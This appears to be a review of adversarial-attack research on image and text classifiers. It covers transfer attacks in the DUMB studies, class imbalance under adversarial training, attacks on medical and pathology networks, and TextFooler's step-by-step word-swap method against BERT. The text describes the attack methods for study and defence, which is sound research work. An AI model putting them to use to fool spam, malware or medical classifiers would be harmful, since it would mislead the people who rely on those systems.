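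With three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11), this made 72 networks, 24 per task. Each network served as the surrogate for seven standard attacks on all 24 networks for its task, including itself. Six simple edits, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square, brought the totals to 13 attacks and 12,960 tests.

A surrogate can match or differ from its target in each of image source, architecture and class balance, so there are eight cases. The values in the last column follow from the design.

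| Case | Source | Architecture | Balance | Model pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | same | same | 24 |
| 2 | same | same | different | 72 |
| 3 | same | different | same | 48 |
| 4 | same | different | different | 144 |
| 5 | different | same | same | 24 |
| 6 | different | same | different | 72 |
| 7 | different | different | same | 48 |
| 8 | different | different | different | 144 |

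Whether the two networks had the same architecture mattered most. Attacks did much better in cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, where the architectures matched, than in the other four, where many attacks almost never worked. The best attack was TI-FGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method built for transfer. On the task with men and women, it fooled the target nearly every time in four of the eight cases. The simple edits beat the optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed.

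This seems to contradict the 2013 result, in which changing the training images hindered the attack more than changing the network's design. But Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones, so networks with the same design had probably also started from the same pretrained weights. The advantage of a shared design may therefore come partly from shared pretraining.

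The attacks were also strong. Alecci and colleagues tuned each one for the highest success on the surrogate and required the altered images to resemble the originals only loosely. They tried L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 77 on a 0–255 scale.

### Weak targets

Attacks transferred poorly between networks that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes, but well between those that distinguished men from women. Distinguishing men from women was also the hardest task without any attack. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three architectures. F1 combines precision (the share of pictures given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of pictures in a class that are given its label), and a perfect score is 1.

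| Task | Bing, 50/50 | Bing, 20/80 | Google, 50/50 | Google, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles or motorbikes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Men or women | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Alecci and colleagues conclude that networks with imperfect performance are more vulnerable, which would put networks for harder tasks, such as detecting hate speech, at greater risk. But their conclusion rests on only three tasks, and Ding and colleagues found the opposite when they reduced clothing pictures to outlines, which made the pictures harder to classify but easier to defend.

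The counting method may also explain some of the difference. The attacks used only pictures that one network, apparently the surrogate, had classified correctly. If the target misclassified some of these pictures even without an attack, those mistakes would count as successful attacks, and the weakest networks make the most mistakes.

### Bing against Google

In the DUMB study, Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction, using networks trained with a 20/80 class balance. On images of men and women, the attacks on Google-trained targets succeeded more often. On cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates nearly overlapped, although the difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.01). They conclude that the choice of dataset affects transfer, but the study doesn't really show how much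 less effective an attack becomes when the surrogate's training images come from a different search engine than the target's.

But in both cases being compared, the surrogate and the target were trained on images from different sources. Measuring the effect of a mismatch would require keeping the target fixed and comparing a surrogate from the same source with one from the other source. A simpler explanation for the difference on men and women is that the Google-trained networks were worse at the task to begin with (0.86 against 0.90). That is a weakness of the target and gives little evidence of how well the surrogate imitated it.

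The two datasets were also probably more alike than a real attacker's and defender's would be. The same people cleaned both by the same rules. They removed duplicates within each dataset but apparently not between the two, so some photographs may be in both. Such overlap can help the attacker, as it can with medical scans.

The more recent *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports clearer numbers from applying the scheme to five networks that detect manipulated faces. Projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time against the detector used to craft the examples, and 89.8% of the time against detectors with other architectures. On faces from a second dataset, the figures were 65.1% and 66.7%. Only the attacked pictures changed, and all the detectors, surrogates and targets alike, had learned from the first dataset, so the drop doesn't show how an attacker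 without the target's training data would do.

### Adversarially trained targets

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the DUMB tests on defended targets. For each task, they trained each of 24 networks in ten ways, once normally and nine times with altered pictures as a fifth of the training data. They ran about 130,000 tests. Most of the nine methods used altered pictures prepared in advance. Only one, adaptive training, created new ones against the network as it learned, as adversarial training normally does.

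The benefit is measured as the relative fall in attack success, so a fall from 50% to 20% counts as 60%. Adaptive training did best overall, with reductions of up to 97% on bicycles and motorbikes. Performance on clean images hardly changed, except that a method mixing two attacks lowered F1 by about 4%.

The defence made the network easier to attack in 20.5% of the assessments, and in those cases the attack success rate rose by an average of 36% relative to its earlier value. This relative increase makes the harm sound worse than it is, because almost three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had previously worked at most a fifth of the time. For example, if an attack succeeds on six of 300 pictures before the defence and nine after it, its success rate rises by 50%, but it succeeds on only three more pictures.

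Marchiori and colleagues report that the defence failed most often in cases 4 and 8, which had 32% and 29% of all failures, but these two cases also contain half of all the model pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a failure rate of roughly 8% to 12% in the four cases with the same architecture and 24% to 27% in the four with different ones. Image source and class balance make little difference to these rates.

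Image source did matter when the stronger attacks were used on images of men and women: the defences helped much less if the surrogate's pictures came from the other search engine. The deepfake detectors showed a similar but sharper limit. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent cut the average success of three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2% on the familiar dataset, but raised it from 53.0% to 58.4% on the unfamiliar faces. Training with the fast gradient sign method raised it to 66.1% on those faces. The detectors were also less accurate on the unfamiliar faces without an attack, which may account for some of the successes. It does not account for the increase, because adversarial training slightly improved the detectors' performance on those faces when they were not attacked.

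### Why the rarer class is easier to attack

Class balance had the clearest effect of any training data property in the DUMB study. When the target model was trained on 20% men and 80% women, TI-FGSM easily made it misclassify men as women. This worked regardless of the balance of the surrogate's data, but became harder as the target's data approached 50/50. Making the target misclassify women as men was extremely hard. Images from the majority class also needed larger changes.

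Alecci and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch in balance can severely weaken an attack. The target's own balance seems to explain the result at least as much, because attacks on the minority class of an imbalanced target succeeded whether or not the surrogate had the same balance.

Class imbalance matters for security, where the rare class is usually the malicious one. A malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless, which is easier than the reverse when the training data contains mostly harmless files.

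Alecci and colleagues created the imbalance by deleting pictures, so the 20/80 training sets were also smaller than the balanced ones, with 4,375 pictures instead of 7,000. A balanced set of 4,375 would have separated the effect of imbalance from the effect of size. Still, a shortage of data alone is unlikely to make one class easier to attack and the other harder, so the imbalance probably caused most of the pattern.

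An example with two bell curves shows how. Suppose each input is a single number. The common class averages +2, the rare class averages −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is 0. If there are 50 common examples for every rare one, nearly all the training examples around 0 are common, and a classifier makes fewer mistakes by calling them all common. The best threshold moves towards the rare class until the two classes are equally dense there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, derive the general formula, which here becomes

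threshold = −ln(K) / (2m)

where K is the imbalance ratio and m is the distance of each class average from zero. For K = 50 and m = 2, the threshold is −0.98. Many rare inputs now lie on the wrong side or just short of it, within easy reach of an attacker, while the common ones are safer than before.

Adversarial training makes this worse. With a budget of 0.5, the simulated attack pushes the classes towards each other, so their averages are in effect only 1.5 from zero. Because the classes overlap more, their relative sizes have more influence on the threshold, which moves to −1.30. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove that in this kind of model adversarial training always leaves the rare class less robust than normal training does. The table gives the error rates for the example with an attack budget of 0.5.

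| Training | Threshold | Rare class, no attack | Rare class, attacked | Common class, no attack | Common class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, either method | 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 50 to 1, normal | −0.98 | 15.3% | 30.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 50 to 1, adversarial | −1.30 | 24.3% | 42.2% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack on the 50-to-1 mixture from 1.2% to 1.1%, but it worsens performance on the rare class.

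The formula also implies that imbalance does less harm when the classes are far apart, because a larger m means a smaller shift. The DUMB networks loosely fit this pattern. Changing the class balance from 50/50 to 20/80 barely lowered the F1 of the Bing-trained networks on bicycles and motorbikes, but lowered it by about 0.04 on men and women.

### Long-tailed data

A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes have many examples and the rest have progressively fewer. The usual test case is a reduced version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. The largest class keeps all 5,000 of its images, the smallest keeps 100, and about 14,000 of the original 50,000 remain.

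*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes the control that the DUMB study lacks. It compares networks adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10, on the long-tailed version, and on a balanced version with as few images as the long-tailed one. The small balanced set lowered accuracy in every class, whereas the long-tailed set lowered it mainly in the rare classes and made the largest classes more robust than in the networks trained on balanced data. So imbalance, unlike a shortage of data, shifts robustness from the rare classes to the common ones, as in the example with two bell curves.

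As the class imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell from 79.5% to 56.7%, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 35.5% to 26.0%. Some of the decline must come from the higher ratio also leaving fewer training images.

Wang and colleagues used a more uneven split, with 5,000 pictures in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 in each of the other five. After normal training, clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones. After adversarial training, it was about 16 times as high, and the network misclassified every test picture from three of the rare classes, attacked or not.

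According to the theorem, adversarial training leaves rare classes worse off than no defence. Cho and colleagues found this on long-tailed CIFAR-10, but with an attack budget of only 2/255. At the usual 8/255, Wu and colleagues' normally trained network had a robust accuracy of zero, so adversarial training could not have lowered it. Adversarial training does reduce the clean accuracy of rare classes at any budget.

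### Giving the rare classes more weight

Class imbalance can be offset by counting each rare example more heavily in the loss. In the example with two bell curves, a weight of 50 moves the threshold back to 0. On real pictures, this works much less well with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 5,000 cats and 50 horses. Raising the weight of the horses from 1 to 150 raised robust accuracy on horses from 0% to about 50%, but lowered it on cats from 100% to about 50%, which is no better than chance with two classes. In normal training, the same change reduced accuracy on cats only slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarially trained networks keeping the features of the two classes less distinct, so that moving the boundary in favour of one class misclassifies more of the other.

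Wu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, RoBal, with four changes to ordinary adversarial training. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, took it apart and found that one of the four did nearly all the work. This is the balanced softmax loss,

loss = −log( n_y · e^(z_y) / Σ nᵢ · e^(zᵢ) )

where zᵢ is the network's score for class i, nᵢ is the number of training examples in that class, and y is the correct class. Multiplying by nᵢ gives the common classes a head start during training, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to overcome it. At test time the head start disappears and the higher scores remain. With this loss alone, a ResNet-18 reached 29.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as with all of RoBal, in about half the training time.

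The other parts of RoBal looked useful partly because they were tested with projected gradient descent, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that some methods for long-tailed data seem robust only because they rescale the network's scores, which makes the gradients used by projected gradient descent misleading. One such method reached 39.1% accuracy under that attack but 28.2% under AutoAttack, no better than ordinary adversarial training. RoBal also normalises its scores. When Yue and colleagues added that step to the balanced softmax loss, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 34.7% under projected gradient descent but fell from 29.5% to 28.4% under AutoAttack.

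### Varied pictures and balanced teachers

Yue and colleagues then found that data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, made networks trained on long-tailed data more robust. RandAugment, a standard method that draws on 14 kinds of alteration such as rotation and brightness changes, raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2% at a ratio of 50. The gains at ratios of 10, 20 and 100 were 1.4, 1.0 and 2.0 points. Augmentation also nearly stopped the robust overfitting that otherwise set in late in training.

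They attribute this to the variety of alterations. Most of the 14 did not help when used alone, and three did harm. Yet adding those three to the other eleven raised robust accuracy from 32.1% to 34.2%, and robustness generally grew with the number of kinds of alteration used.

They present this as a contrast with balanced data, where earlier studies had found that augmentation alone does not improve robustness. The contrast is doubtful because they also cite a 2023 paper by Li and Spratling whose title states that it can, and because they did not test a balanced set as small as their long-tailed one. Augmentation may help mainly because the long-tailed set has only 14,000 pictures, rather than because it is imbalanced.

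Cho and colleagues built a second training set with equal classes by repeating images from rare classes and dropping images from common ones, then adversarially trained a teacher network on it. They trained the final network on the full long-tailed data with the balanced softmax loss, and also trained it to imitate the teacher's outputs. The table compares methods on a ResNet-18 at a ratio of 50, each at its best point in training. The third method perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

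| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Rarest class, clean | Rarest class, robust (projected gradient descent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.7% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| Balanced softmax loss | 68.4% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| Weight perturbation | 51.7% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 28.8% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
| Balanced teacher | 70.8% | 34.3% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

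Weight perturbation has higher overall robust accuracy than RoBal, but almost any attack on its rarest class succeeds. A developer who cared most about that class would pick the wrong network by looking only at the overall figure. RoBal's 33.1% is probably too high, since it was measured with an attack that RoBal's rescaled scores make less effective. Cho and colleagues highlight a gain of 20.3 points on the rarest class, but this compares networks at the end of training, after RoBal had overfitted. When each network is taken at its best stage of training, the gap is 3.8 points.

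*TAET* (2025) addresses misleading averages with a measure called balanced robustness, and also presents a two-stage training method. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) instead adapts the perturbation used in adversarial training.

Class size alone does not determine how robust a class is. Cats are the fourth-largest class in long-tailed CIFAR-10, but Yue and colleagues found them the least robust, behind classes with far fewer images. Wu and colleagues saw the same weakness in balanced data, where the features of cats overlap with those of other animals. Weighting classes by size would therefore give cats too little weight. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) therefore attack the network at intervals during training, record which classes it mistakes for which, and widen the margins at the boundaries where most errors occur.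 They report consistent gains in robustness over earlier methods on long-tailed benchmarks.

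## Medical images and ImageNet pre-training

Shared starting weights may partly explain why attacks in the DUMB study transferred so easily between networks of the same design. Testing this requires a comparison with networks that start from random weights, and the most detailed such comparison comes from medical imaging.

Developers of medical image classifiers, like those of language models, usually pre-train a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it for its intended task, in most cases adjusting all the layers. They rely on pre-training because labelled scans are scarce. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022), scans are expensive to collect, some diseases are rare, and legal and ethical rules limit sharing. ImageNet weights are free to download, so networks that classify chest X-rays have often been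 trained first on photographs of things like dogs and vehicles.

Pre-training helps most when the medical dataset is small and its images resemble those in ImageNet. Matsoukas and colleagues found that with 224,000 chest X-rays, pre-training raised the AUC of a ResNet-50 only from 0.796 to 0.800. AUC is the probability that a network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 25,000 pictures of skin lesions, pre-training raised recall from 0.664 to 0.795.

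### Transfer attacks in three specialties

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested whether pre-training also helps an attacker. They used three datasets: 88,702 photographs of the retina, for detecting diabetic eye disease that needs a referral; 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions; and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue, some containing breast cancer metastases. They set aside 10% to 20% of each dataset for testing and split the rest into two halves with no patients in common.

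The attacker could not query the target and crafted adversarial examples on a surrogate, using either the fast gradient sign method or 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The target and surrogate were each an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121. Bortsova and colleagues tried six L-infinity budgets and chose the largest whose perturbations still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, which was 0.02 on pixels that run from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. As a check, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, and these shuffled versions lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01.

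The table shows the target's AUC when both networks trained on the same half of the data, averaged over the two attacks and the two designs.

| Design | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
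| Same | random | random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | random | random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.00 means the attack reversed the ranking, so practically every diseased retina scored lower than every healthy one. The pre-trained retina networks were the study's most accurate without an attack and its least accurate under attack. They were also easier to fool than randomly initialized networks when the surrogate's design differed from the target's.

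For retinal images, the danger came from the match between the surrogate and the target. A randomly initialized surrogate lowered the AUC of a pre-trained target of the same design only to 0.80. The X-ray results are less clear, because pre-trained targets did worse than randomly initialized ones (0.59 against 0.64) even when the surrogate was randomly initialized and had a different design. In the model-by-model results in Bortsova and colleagues' supplement, this gap comes from DenseNet-121 alone.

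The lymph node networks were an exception, as attacks transferred more easily between randomly initialised networks than between pre-trained ones, whether or not the architectures matched. Bortsova and colleagues note that the effect of pre-training on attacks tracked its benefit to accuracy. Pre-training raised the clean AUC by 0.08 for the retina, by 0.03 for X-rays and not at all for lymph nodes. Three tasks are too few to establish such a rule, but it is plausible. Matsoukas and colleagues found that the lymph node dataset was the largest of the five they studied and the least like ImageNet, so the pre-trained features suit it poorly and there is enough data to replace them. That would explain why pre-training did not make attacks transfer more easily here, but not why it made them transfer less easily.

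### Disjoint training data

Bortsova and colleagues then kept the target fixed and changed the surrogate's training data, which the DUMB study did not do for Bing and Google. All networks in this test started from random weights. The table again shows the target's AUC.

| Surrogate's design | Surrogate's training data | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
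| Same | same half as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | 50% of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | same half as the target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | 50% of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The attack was weaker when the attacker's model and the target were trained on separate halves of the data, especially for lymph node images, even though the halves came from the same source and were about the same size. An attacker using scans from another hospital's machines would probably do even worse. When the two models already differed in design, training them on separate images made little further difference, except for retina images.

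The retina average combines different results for the network designs. Training the surrogate on the other half of the data made the attack much weaker against Inception-v3 but no weaker against DenseNet-121, whose AUC under the fast gradient sign method was 0.45 with either half. DenseNet-121's AUC rose to 0.76 only when the surrogate had a smaller training set. The amount of data an attacker has can therefore matter more than whether the target was trained on the same data.

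Many hospitals have only a small private dataset. To imitate this, Bortsova and colleagues trained target networks on a tenth of one half of each dataset (about 3,900 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 lymph node images) and surrogates on all of the other half. When both networks were pre-trained and had the same design, attacks made with the surrogate lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 for the retina, from 0.69 to 0.58 for X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 for lymph nodes. Keeping the scans private evidently did little to protect the retina network when its starting weights were public.

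When both networks started from random weights, the attack lowered the AUC by at most 0.03. But the small retina network performed poorly even without the attack, with an AUC of only 0.61.

### Why shared starting weights help an attacker

A linear classifier shows how starting weights can matter after training. Ordinary gradient descent changes its weights only in directions in which the training inputs vary. Any component of the starting weights in other directions remains unchanged, and an attacker can exploit it, as with the tilted classifiers of Tanay and colleagues.

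Suppose the surviving part has length 3 and the learned part has length 1, at right angles to it, so the whole weight vector has length √10. An attacker who can inspect the target needs the same small change whatever the starting weights were. For an attacker with a surrogate, the L2 change needed grows as the two weight vectors point in less similar directions:

change needed with a surrogate = (change needed with the target) / cos(angle between the two weight vectors)

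If the two classifiers share their starting weights but learn unrelated things, the cosine is 9/10, and the attacker needs a change only 1.1 times as large. If they start from unrelated weights but learn the same thing, the cosine is 1/10, and the change must be ten times as large.

There is direct evidence that real, nonlinear networks also stay similar to each other after fine-tuning. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays, using a similarity score that is 1 for matching features and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights scored 0.82 in an early group of layers and 0.16 in the last group. Two networks trained from random weights scored 0.04 in the last group and below 0.01 in all the others. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes.

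Attacks may transfer between pre-trained networks because the networks share ImageNet features, or only because they started from the same weights. Bortsova and colleagues' comparison of pre-trained and random pairs of the same design cannot separate these explanations, because only the pre-trained pairs had identical starting weights. Two other findings suggest that the ImageNet features matter. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks trained from the same random weights ended up in separate low-loss regions, unlike fine-tuned ones. Attacks also passed easily between pre-trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 retina networks, which cannot have the same weights because their designs differ.

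### Perturbations made from ordinary photographs

If fine-tuned networks keep their ImageNet features, an attacker might be able to design an attack on them without any medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tested this with universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and works through 100,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, it uses the fast gradient sign method to make a small change to the pattern, keeping the pattern within a size limit.

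The targets were Inception-v3 networks for skin lesions, chest X-rays and OCT scans, which are cross-sections of the retina. The pattern's norm was 4% of an average image's norm, or 8% for OCT. Minagi and colleagues then used patterns twice as large to attack networks trained from random weights. The table shows how often each pattern changed the network's answer.

| Target's starting weights | Source of the pattern | Skin | Chest X-ray | OCT |
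|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs | about 80% | about 50% | 40–60% |
| Random (pattern twice as large) | photographs | 50.0% | 22.2% | 75.3% |
| Random (pattern twice as large) | medical training images | 92.7% | 45.9% | 74.5% |
| Random (pattern twice as large) | random noise | 7.3% | 0.4% | 9.9% |

The 50% for X-rays understates the attack's effect. The pattern made the network classify nearly every X-ray as normal, and half of the test X-rays were normal, so the network missed most of the pneumonia cases. Patterns made from Open Images, another collection of photographs, worked about as well as those from ImageNet, so the attacker does not need the pictures used in pre-training.

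On skin lesions and X-rays, photographs gave a much weaker attack against randomly started networks, even with the larger pattern. This fits the idea that ImageNet features survive fine-tuning, but part of the difference on X-rays arises because the randomly started network was harder to fool with either kind of image. In an earlier study of the same tasks, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) made patterns from the medical training images. These fooled a pre-trained X-ray network 81.7% of the time at 4%, but a randomly started one only 45.9% of the time at 8%. OCT is a clear exception, because photographs worked as well as medical scans against a network that had never trained on photographs.

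These attacks also use the target's own gradients, so the attacker needs access to the network, though not to the medical images. They therefore do not test whether a surrogate can reproduce the shared features. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this. SAM is a public model that outlines objects in pictures, and developers have fine-tuned it for medical scans, among other things. Xia and colleagues crafted perturbations using only the public SAM, without access to the fine-tuned models, their data or their tasks, and report that the perturbations misled several fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning changes the gradients, so they added noise during the attack to make it depend less on the exact weights. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports the same kind of inherited weakness outside medicine, in models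 that caption pictures and answer questions about them.

### Attackers who have the network itself

Random initialization makes a network harder to imitate but offers little protection from an attacker who can inspect it. When the attacker had the randomly initialized skin network's gradients and training data, the attack still changed its prediction on 92.7% of images. Bortsova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR networks with adversarial training. Ordinary ImageNet pre-training did not make these networks more robust to white-box attacks, but adversarial pre-training did. It is not known whether adversarial pre-training would also hinder transfer attacks.

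An earlier white-box study by Ma and colleagues concluded that medical networks are easier to attack than networks for ordinary photographs, because much smaller changes fool them. Bortsova and colleagues doubt that this holds for transfer attacks, which in their tests often needed visible changes to be most effective.

Adversarial training is the more direct defence against white-box attacks. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports that it made medical classifiers much more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. Hirano and colleagues found that it rarely helped against universal perturbations, but they trained on ten precomputed perturbations at a time instead of computing a new attack at each step.

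### What it costs to avoid ImageNet weights

How much performance a network loses by starting from random weights instead of pre-trained ones depends mainly on how many scans the developer has. With Bortsova and colleagues' larger training sets, random weights lowered AUC by 0.08 for retinal images and 0.03 for X-rays, and made no difference for lymph nodes. With the small sets, the loss was 0.27 for retinal images and 0.05 for X-rays, while the lymph node network did slightly better without pre-training. In Minagi and colleagues' tests, the skin network's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.2% without pre-training, but the X-ray and OCT networks came within 0.2 percentage points of their pre-trained versions after six times as many passes through the data.

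The loss of 0.27 is probably not typical. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on 5,000 retinal photographs and reached an AUC of 0.946 with pre-training and 0.922 without. With the full dataset of around 200,000, it reached 0.967 and 0.964. Bortsova and colleagues used different photographs and labels, but their much lower AUC of 0.61 suggests that their small retina network had trained badly, and that a few thousand scans can be enough without pre-training. If so, the network's near-immunity to transfer attacks is also poor evidence about networks that work well.

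Raghu and colleagues also designed smaller networks, about a third the size of the standard ones. Trained on 5,000 photographs from random starting weights, these networks reached 0.936, only 0.01 below the pre-trained ResNet-50. With a custom design like this, an attacker could no longer copy the architecture or the starting weights, though Raghu and colleagues did not test it against attacks.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend considering such changes when someone has a motive to manipulate the results, as with an insurance claim, but only alongside explicit defences and only if performance does not fall much. They also advise developers to publish how they evaluated the system but keep its design and the names of public training datasets secret. Hiding a standard design probably helps little, since an attacker could try the few popular networks in turn.

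### Medical foundation models

Another option is to pre-train on medical images, which Minagi and colleagues suggested but did not test. Pathologists can now download foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on tissue slides, in some cases millions of them. A developer typically leaves such a model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its features.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, found that these models also share weaknesses. They used a model called UNI2-h to craft one fixed pattern that makes the features of altered images as different as possible from those of the originals. This requires neither the developer's classifier nor its training data. They then added the pattern to new images of nine types of colorectal tissue. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell from 97.4% to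 12.3%, about chance level. The pattern also reduced accuracy with two foundation models not used to craft it, from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath.

The attack was most damaging when the target used the same model the attacker had downloaded, as the Bortsova study would predict. But it also transferred between models with different weights, so replacing ImageNet with medical images does not remove the problem. In the earlier study, pathology was the exception in that fine-tuning could overwrite the ImageNet features. A developer who leaves a foundation model unchanged keeps all its features, including those vulnerable to attack.

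The two studies are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 20 steps, about eight times the earlier limit. The models also resemble one another in design and training method, which may explain some of the transfer. However, the pattern also worked on two pathology networks with an older, convolutional design. It lowered the accuracy of one, KimiaNet, from 92.8% to 46.9% on one set of images.

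A diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide, not a single small image. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern crafted on its own image encoder. Accuracy on one hormone-receptor test fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. They conclude that combining many images does not cancel the attack, but the damage was far smaller than on single images.

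## Text classifiers

Developers of text classifiers also tend to start from public weights. They usually take a language model such as BERT, which Google pre-trained on a large body of English text, and fine-tune it on labelled examples to sort film reviews by sentiment or to flag hate speech. An attacker cannot simply reuse the methods that work on images, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or words, and a person can see every change.

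Most research therefore requires the altered text to keep its meaning rather than look identical. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes one method, translating a text into another language and back, but swapping words is more common. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "A dull film with a clumsy plot" as negative. If replacing "dull" with "drab" changes the label to positive, the attack has succeeded by altering one word in seven. Unlike the adversarial prompts used against chatbots, such an attack is meant only to change a label.

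### How a word-swap attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that many later studies use. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters, and proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out words such as "the".
2. For the top word, find up to 50 near-synonyms and keep those that are the same part of speech.
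3. Try each one in the text and discard any that takes a similarity score for the whole text below a threshold.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and move on to the next word.

If the classifier gives the film review a "negative" score of 0.95, and that score falls to 0.60 without "dull" and 0.90 without "clumsy", the attack starts with "dull". The table shows the attack's results against BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Similarity is the cosine between numerical representations of the original and altered texts, and is 1 for identical texts.

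| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
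| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

These figures are not directly comparable with robust accuracy on images. An image attack has a fixed perturbation budget, but TextFooler keeps changing words until it succeeds or runs out of candidates, and the experimenter counts the edits afterwards. On AG News it changed more than a fifth of the words. Jin and colleagues report that human judges found the altered texts similar in meaning to the originals and still gave them the right labels. But *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) leaves such attacks out of its tests because they often change what a sentence means. For example, a classifier may not be wrong to change its answer when "dull" becomes "quiet".

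An attack's success depends a great deal on searching for the right word. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tried a set of predefined edits on a text-message spam filter built on a smaller version of BERT, and the edits barely changed the filter's confidence in the cases shown.

### Predicting robustness before training

These attacks are slow because each altered text needs hundreds or thousands of queries. In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) asked whether a developer could predict a classifier's robustness from its fine-tuning data alone, without running the attacks.

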